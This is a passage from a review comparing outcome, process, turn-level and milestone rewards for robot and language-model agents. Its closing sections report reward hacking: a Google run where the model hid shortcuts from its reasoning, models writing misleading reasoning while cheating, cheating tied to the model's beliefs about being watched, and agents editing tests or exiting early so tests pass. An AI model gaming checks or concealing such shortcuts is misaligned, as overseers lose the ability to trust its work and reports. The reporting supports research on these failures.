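| Plus preferences between whole attempts | 43.9% | 18.0% | 53.6% | 22.6% |
| Plus preferences between stages | 51.6% | 20.8% | 60.5% | 27.7% |

Comparing stages did better in all four columns, though the 2.8-point gap for OpenVLA on ManiSkill3 could be chance. The stage version also used a hand-written penalty for each stage, such as the average distance between the gripper and the object, so it had extra information beyond the stage labels. Practice mattered far more than the type of comparison. A rival method that let OpenVLA practise in the simulator reached 92.5% and 70.5%.

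### Preferences at several levels

A system can also combine comparisons of whole attempts with comparisons of their parts. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Solving the Granularity Mismatch*, do this for language-model agents that carry out household tasks in text, shop online and query databases. Their method, hierarchical preference learning, trains on three kinds of pairs:

- an expert's whole attempt and a worse attempt by the agent
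- everything the expert and the agent did after a given decision point
- a group of expert actions, such as fetching an apple from the fridge, and the same number of agent actions from the same point.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, the method averaged 67.3, compared with 63.5 for training on whole attempts and 63.8 for training on what follows each decision. Removing the action groups hurt performance more than removing either of the other levels.

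The groups didn't need to match meaningful stages closely. When Gao and colleagues cut the attempts into groups of three actions, the average was 66.3, only a point below the version in which GPT-4o found the boundaries. The training schedule, which started with short groups and obvious differences, also helped. In a separate test, removing it lowered the average from 67.8 to 65.3.

Each policy in a robot hierarchy can be trained on its own preferences. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), a survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning, describes systems that learn a reward for each skill. In these systems, a language model reads a description of the skill and chooses which of two observations fits it better. *Direct Preference Optimization for Primitive-Enabled Hierarchical RL* (2024) describes earlier work that learned a reward for the high-level policy from human feedback, to reduce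 the instability of training both levels together.

### When comparing across stages helps

Comparisons between stages do show that the later stage is closer to the goal, which is useful for measuring progress. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* uses a vision-language model to compare images from any point in the task. A Bradley–Terry model then turns the choices into a shaping potential, which gives the robot no reason to keep holding the handle.

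This use of the labels also tolerates mistakes. On four simulated tasks, the vision-language model was right only 48% to 59% of the time, and it chose the second image in at least 80% of comparisons on every task. Always choosing the same position would have scored 49.5%. Agents trained with the potential still did at least as well as those trained with only a sparse reward. When a reward learned from such labels was added directly, without the potential, it interfered with learning on three of the five tasks in the main comparison.

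Clear instructions can make comparisons between stages easier to answer. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a vision-language model ranks whole lists of images instead of pairs, and the prompt for pressing a button gives the button's position priority over the position of the robot's fingers. *SPEAR* (2026) instead predicts which comparisons a vision-language model will be able to answer, and selects those that are also informative. This avoids ambiguous comparisons without assuming that the ambiguity comes from a difference in stage.

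Preferences can also be about outcomes alone. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats a preference between two whole attempts as a weaker form of a reward for the outcome, because it reveals only the difference between them. Zakharov and Whiteson (2025), in *GoalLadder*, rank single images by how close they are to the finished task:

1. After an attempt, a vision-language model compares some of its images with the best goal image so far, and the system keeps any that look better.
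2. The model compares the saved images with one another, and each gets a rating like a chess player's. The rating formula is the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale.
3. The top-rated image becomes the target for a goal-image reward.

Repeated comparisons reduce the effect of any single mistake. GoalLadder succeeded about 95% of the time on seven simple simulated tasks, compared with about 45% for the best competing method. On the five robot-arm tasks, it needed about 4,500 comparisons. PEBBLE needed about 15,000 labels to reach the same level, even though its labels were based on the true reward. The counts aren't directly comparable, because PEBBLE's labels compared clips and GoalLadder's compared single images.

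GoalLadder compares images from any point in an attempt, and its results show that an agent can learn short tasks without limiting comparisons to the same stage. But the method relies on a single image to show progress, so it would have trouble with a closed drawer, because the image doesn't show whether the drawer is empty.

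## Do language-model agents learn better from outcomes or from rewarded steps?

Most of the robots described so far started with little skill at their task, so a reward for success alone gave them almost nothing to learn from. A language model often starts with more skill because it has been trained on text and on examples of similar tasks. It may already succeed in a fifth or a third of its attempts, so a reward for finishing arrives often enough to be useful, and rewards for intermediate steps add less.

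A language-model agent works in turns. In each turn, it writes text that usually includes its reasoning, takes an action such as a web search, a click or an edit to a program, and reads the result. An outcome reward is a single score for the final answer or the finished task. A process reward scores each step of the reasoning, such as one line of a mathematical solution. A turn-level reward scores each action. The agent receives a milestone reward when it reaches a checkpoint, such as the page for creating a new project.

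Outcome rewards and step rewards overlap in practice. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a process reward model that scores whole turns, where each score estimates the reward the agent will eventually earn. By that definition, a search is good if it makes success more likely, whether or not it looks like progress.

According to the 2025 survey *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems*, most studies of agents that research a question over many turns still used outcome rewards, scoring only the final step. Some outcome rewards measure the quality of the research indirectly. One depends on whether a separate language model can answer the question from the evidence the agent collected.

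### Credit for each turn

Many developers train language models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt gets credit according to how its reward compares with the others:

credit = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes the text of an attempt more likely if its credit is positive and less likely if it is negative.

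Suppose an agent has to find out when a film's director was born. It searches for the film in the first turn, searches for the director in the second and answers in the third. The table shows four attempts and three methods of assigning credit. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares these three methods.

| Attempt | First search | Second search | Answer | Outcome reward: credit for every turn | Merged reward: credit for every turn | Turn-level reward: credit for turns 1, 2 and 3 |
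|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Useful | Useful | Right | +1 | +1.34 | +1.75, +1.5, +1 |
| B | Useful | Useless | Wrong | −1 | −0.45 | +0.25, −1.5, −1 |
| C | Useless | Useful | Right | +1 | +0.45 | −0.25, +1.5, +1 |
| D | Useless | Useless | Wrong | −1 | −1.34 | −1.75, −1.5, −1 |

The outcome rewards are 1, 0, 1 and 0, so their average and standard deviation are both 0.5. Attempt B's useful first search gets a credit of −1 because the attempt's answer was wrong, and attempt C's useless first search gets +1 because its answer was right.

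A merged reward adds a point for each useful search, which gives the four attempts totals of 3, 1, 2 and 0. These totals distinguish the attempts better, but every turn in an attempt still gets the same credit.

The turn-level method first compares each turn with the same turn in the other attempts. It then adds part of the credit from later turns, in this example half of the next turn's credit and a quarter of the credit from the turn after that. The first search in attempt B gets 1 − 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, so training now slightly encourages it.

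The comparison in the example isn't quite fair because the second searches followed different first searches. Wei and colleagues instead continue each attempt in several ways from the same point. With groups of eight, this takes 8 attempts for a two-turn task, 64 for three turns and just over a billion for 11 turns.

GRPO gives every step in an attempt equal credit from an outcome reward, but other algorithms do not. With PPO, for example, if a useful search raises the critic's estimated chance of success from 0.5 to 0.8, the search can get a credit of about 0.3 even though only the final answer earns a reward.

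### From mathematics to DeepSeek-R1

The debate over language models began with school mathematics. In *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind compared feedback on final answers with feedback on each step. Both methods led to similar numbers of wrong answers, and feedback on final answers needed fewer human labels. But the model needed feedback on its steps, or a reward model that imitated such feedback, to get the reasoning right as well.

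*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) used harder problems. A reward model trained on people's labels for individual steps picked correct solutions to 78% of the test problems, more than one trained only on final answers. Both reward models chose among solutions that a language model had already written, so the study did not test whether the model trained on step labels would also provide better rewards for reinforcement learning.

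DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, relied on outcomes for R1, the reasoning model that it released in January 2025. It trained R1 with GRPO and simple checks, such as whether a mathematical answer matched the known one or a program passed its tests. DeepSeek had also tried process reward models and gave three reasons for abandoning them:

- It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct, because automatic labels are unreliable and people can't label enough steps by hand.
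- A language model that trains against a learned judge finds ways to exploit it, and retraining the judge makes the whole process more complicated.

DeepSeek still considered such judges useful for ranking finished answers, which is how the OpenAI study used them. DeepSeek's first objection applies less to agents, because each turn is a natural step. The second is also weaker when the environment shows whether an action worked. The third still applies whenever a learned model supplies the scores.

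### Rewarding each search

Wei and colleagues tested the three kinds of reward on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. In the first experiment, the agent made one search and then answered a trivia question. The intermediate rewards were for using the search tool correctly and for finding results that contained the answer. In the second experiment, the agent had up to four turns, and another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged each turn. The percentages below are the share of answers that exactly matched an accepted answer.

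| Reward | Two turns, GRPO | Up to four turns, PPO, average of seven datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 0% | 43.2% |
| Merged | 33.5% | 42.9% |
| Turn-level | 50.1% | 44.7% |

Turn-level rewards appear to matter much more in one column than in the other. In the first experiment, the merged and turn-level versions used the same kinds of reward, so the 16.6-point gap is good evidence for giving each turn its own credit. The agent trained on outcomes alone scored 0%, below the untrained model's 4.7%, and ended up making no successful searches. Its training had evidently broken down, so its score is a poor guide to what outcome rewards can achieve.

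In the second experiment, adding turn-level rewards to outcome rewards raised the result by only 1.5 points. The algorithm mattered more. GRPO with only an outcome reward averaged 35.1% on the same datasets, 8.1 points below PPO. PPO's critic may already supply much of the information that turn-level rewards would add. Wei and colleagues took the merged result in this column from earlier work, so the comparison isn't controlled.

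Turn-level rewards also made training more stable. PPO without them often collapsed, and when it did, Wei and colleagues used the last stable version of the agent. The agent trained with turn-level rewards put its answers in the required format 99.9% of the time, compared with 89.5% for the agent trained on outcomes alone. A badly formatted answer can count as wrong even if its content is right, so some of the 1.5-point gain may come from better formatting rather than better searching.

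Wei and colleagues also trained a smaller model to play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The agent with turn-level rewards had the highest success rate of the five they compared. However, each puzzle had only one box, so the agent earned the reward for putting a box on a target only when it solved the puzzle. Before then, it received only a reward for correct formatting and a small penalty for each step that left the puzzle unsolved. Neither shows whether a particular push was useful, so this experiment doesn't test rewards for progress.

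### Milestones on websites

In *A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) tested milestones on longer tasks. Their agents used websites modelled on real ones, including a forum, a shop and the software-project site GitLab. The median attempt took about 11 actions.

Gemini-2.5-Pro, a larger model from Google, divided each task into milestones, typically four. For the instruction to create a public project called "awesome-llms" and add three members, the milestones were:

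1. Open the page for new projects.
2. Enter the name and make the project public.
3. Create the project.
4. Add the members.

Wang and colleagues' method, MiRA, converts the milestones into a progress score. Suppose a successful attempt reaches the first three at actions 2, 5 and 6 and ends at action 12. Its progress is 0.25 at action 2, 0.5 at action 5 and 0.75 at action 6, then rises steadily to 1 at action 12. A network trained on successful attempts learns to predict these scores. During practice, the agent receives 1 for completing the task. After each action, it also receives the predicted change in progress multiplied by a weight, such as 0.3. This bonus resembles potential-based shaping, but it omits the discount factor, so it doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

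The main comparison was with WebRL, an earlier method that rewards only outcomes. For the Gemma model, both methods had the same starting point and number of training rounds.

| Model and test | WebRL, outcomes only | MiRA, with milestones |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12B, 165 selected tasks | 35.1% | 43.0% |
| Gemma3-12B, full set of 812 tasks | 24.0% | 30.4% |
| Llama3.1-8B, 165 selected tasks | 38.8% | 41.2% |

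The gap for Llama is small enough to be due to chance, and WebRL's developers had reported 42.4% in their own setup. The result for Gemma is stronger. When Wang and colleagues removed only the progress score from MiRA, Gemma's success rate fell to about 35%, so the milestones seem to account for the gain.

The milestones also gave the agent information from a larger model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, which wrote them and checked whether the agent had reached them. An agent trained only on outcomes had no such help. But Gemini-2.5-Pro completed only 23.0% of the tasks itself, so the smaller agent did not simply learn to copy a more successful one. Listing the stages of a web task may be easier than carrying them out.

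Wang and colleagues chose milestones because, in 42% to 49% of failures, existing agents got stuck partway through a task and repeated actions that achieved nothing. Before training with milestones, their own agent rarely got past the second milestone, but by the end of training it usually worked through them in order.

### Recovering from mistakes

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, examined what agents learn from outcomes alone. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with GRPO, then placed the trained and untrained versions in identical situations and sampled 16 actions from each. The two tasks were FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid without falling into holes, and writing code over several turns. In both, a program could score single actions.

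| | FrozenLake | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Situations where the trained model chose better actions | 42.8% | 46.8% |
| The same, just after a deliberate mistake | 65.7% | 67.3% |
| Success after a mistake, trained model | 51.3% | 38.5% |
| Success after a mistake, untrained model | 38.6% | 22.9% |

Training made the model better at completing tasks, but it improved the model's choice of individual actions only after something had gone wrong. On the programming task, its score for whole attempts rose by 0.331 during training while its average score for single steps fell by 0.097. An outcome reward does not discourage mistakes that the model can correct later without lowering its final reward.

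Recovery takes extra turns. When Zhu and colleagues allowed fewer turns, the trained model's lead over the untrained one shrank, and on some tasks the untrained model did better. This would matter most for an agent whose actions are hard to undo, such as one that makes payments.

Rewards for individual moves partly solved this problem in FrozenLake, where a program can calculate the exact value of every move. An agent that received those values as rewards did much better when it had few turns. So did an agent trained with GiGPO, which assigns credit to individual turns.

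The benefit disappeared on BFCL, a test of software tool use where nobody can calculate the exact value of a step. With few turns, GiGPO and PPO did about as well as GRPO with an outcome reward. This is the clearest evidence against step-level credit among these experiments, and it suggests that the quality of the scores matters more than their frequency.

Zhu and colleagues also introduced BudgetMix RL, which keeps the outcome reward but varies the number of turns the agent may take during training. It improved performance across different turn limits and reduced the decline in single-step quality. Designers may therefore be able to get more careful actions without scoring each one.

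### Does the advantage grow with task length?

There is a good theoretical reason to expect the advantage of step rewards to grow as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent gets each turn right 80% of the time, and one mistake ruins the attempt. It then completes a three-turn task 51% of the time, an 11-turn task 8.6% of the time and a 30-turn task 0.12% of the time. If GRPO makes eight attempts at each task, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.7% for three turns, 51% for 11 and only 1% for 30. When all eight fail, they get the same reward, and because GRPO compares attempts with each other, the model learns nothing from them. Milestone rewards would still distinguish an attempt that failed at turn 25 from one that failed at turn 2.

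This calculation assumes that one mistake ruins the attempt, which is too pessimistic for many tasks. Zhu and colleagues' agents often recovered from mistakes, so real agents may get useful outcome rewards on longer tasks than the calculation implies.

The experimental evidence is indirect. In Wei and colleagues' PPO experiment, turn-level rewards added an average of 0.6 points on three sets of general questions and 2.1 points on four sets of questions that required combining several facts. The multi-fact questions usually need more searches, but they are also harder in other ways, and both gains are small.

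On websites, milestones added 13.4 points on GitLab tasks and 14.3 on tasks in a shop's administration pages, but nothing on map tasks. Wang and colleagues attribute the large gains to tasks whose steps must happen in a strict order. This fits the pattern in robotics, where sensitivity to order helped most on strongly ordered tasks, but a strictly ordered task isn't necessarily a long one. Each site had only a few dozen test tasks.

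In FrozenLake, however, the exact step rewards helped most when the agent had few turns. A tight turn limit leaves no time to correct mistakes, and a long task gives the agent more chances to make them. To separate these effects, an experiment would have to vary the number of necessary steps and the number of spare turns independently. All the tasks in this section are also short compared with the 500-step robot tasks, so they give little direct evidence about agents that take hundreds of actions.

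### When rewarded steps lead the agent astray

If milestones are worth too much, an agent can learn to collect them instead of finishing the task. Wang and colleagues varied the weight on the progress score in a shorter version of their training:

| Weight | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30.9% |
| 0.1 | 31.5% |
| 0.3 | 36.4% |
| 0.5 | 28.5% |
| 0.8 | 25.5% |

Ignoring discounting, a failed attempt that reaches three of the four milestones earns 0.225 when the milestone weight is 0.3 and 0.6 when it is 0.8. A success earns 1.3 and 1.8 respectively, so the higher weight raises the failure's reward from about a sixth of a success's to a third. A weight of 0.8 did worse than not rewarding milestones at all. The useful range seems to be narrow, and a designer can find it only by testing.

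The milestones were also imperfect. In a sample of attempts by an agent trained with MiRA, 21% of those that reached every milestone still failed, for example because the final answer was wrong. About 40% of the successful attempts missed at least one milestone according to the checker. Some of these attempts had probably followed another valid route, and the reward gave them less credit for it. With six milestones instead of three, attempts that reached all of them were more likely to succeed, but more of the successful attempts missed at least one.

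Milestone rewards don't help an agent that can't reach the first milestone. Wang and colleagues point out that such an agent still learns from outcomes alone. They suggest reducing the milestone rewards as training goes on, so that the final agent depends only on the real task.

Wei and colleagues split each attempt into separate turns and used PPO to train agents on each turn as if it were a complete task. With turn-level rewards, these agents answered 29.3% of questions correctly, compared with 33.5% with only an outcome reward. They often scored well on individual turns but gave wrong final answers. Turn-level rewards had helped when PPO trained on whole attempts, so the agents trained on separate turns probably did worse because nothing in their training connected an early search to its later consequences.

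### Shortcuts that the model stops mentioning

Rewarding the reasoning carries another risk, because a model can change what it writes without changing what it does. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a small Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run did not contribute to any released model.

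According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms associated with reward hacking became 61% less common in the model's reasoning over the course of training, but signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose there were 100 shortcuts at the start and the number rose by the same 26%. The model would have mentioned about 89 of the first 100 and about 80 of the 126 at the end. Someone who counted shortcuts by reading the reasoning would have seen a fall of about 10%, even though the actual number rose.

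In a comparable run without this penalty on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention shortcuts less, but weaker evidence that it made the model take more of them, since shortcuts can also become more common as a model learns what earns reward.

Dragan and Popa cite the episode as a reason Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The same concern applies to any process reward whose judge reads the reasoning, even if the reward is meant only to improve the reasoning's quality. A turn-level reward based on an action's effects, such as whether a search found the right page, avoids this particular pressure on the reasoning.

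### Altered tests and other false outcomes

Outcome rewards have their own loopholes. An agent repairing a program usually earns its reward when the tests pass. It can earn the same reward without fixing the program, by editing the tests or by making the program report success and exit before the tests run.

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports consistent reward hacking during reinforcement learning across a range of open models and settings. In training runs that included a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, the models learned to hack while writing reasoning that suggested they were really solving the problem. The penalty covers all of a model's text, including its reasoning, so it may have discouraged the models from writing about cheating if the original model would rarely have done so. Misleading reasoning can therefore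 appear even when nobody sets out to reward or punish individual steps.

Partial credit may also affect whether a model cheats. *Why do models task game* found that DeepSeek v4 Pro's cheating depended partly on whether partial success would earn points, and partly on the model's beliefs about how closely people were watching and how capable the grader was. A designer who adds milestones should therefore check how often the agent cheats as well as how often it succeeds.

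Putting the tests where the agent can't edit them closes one loophole. But if the agent can still read them, it can write a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers.
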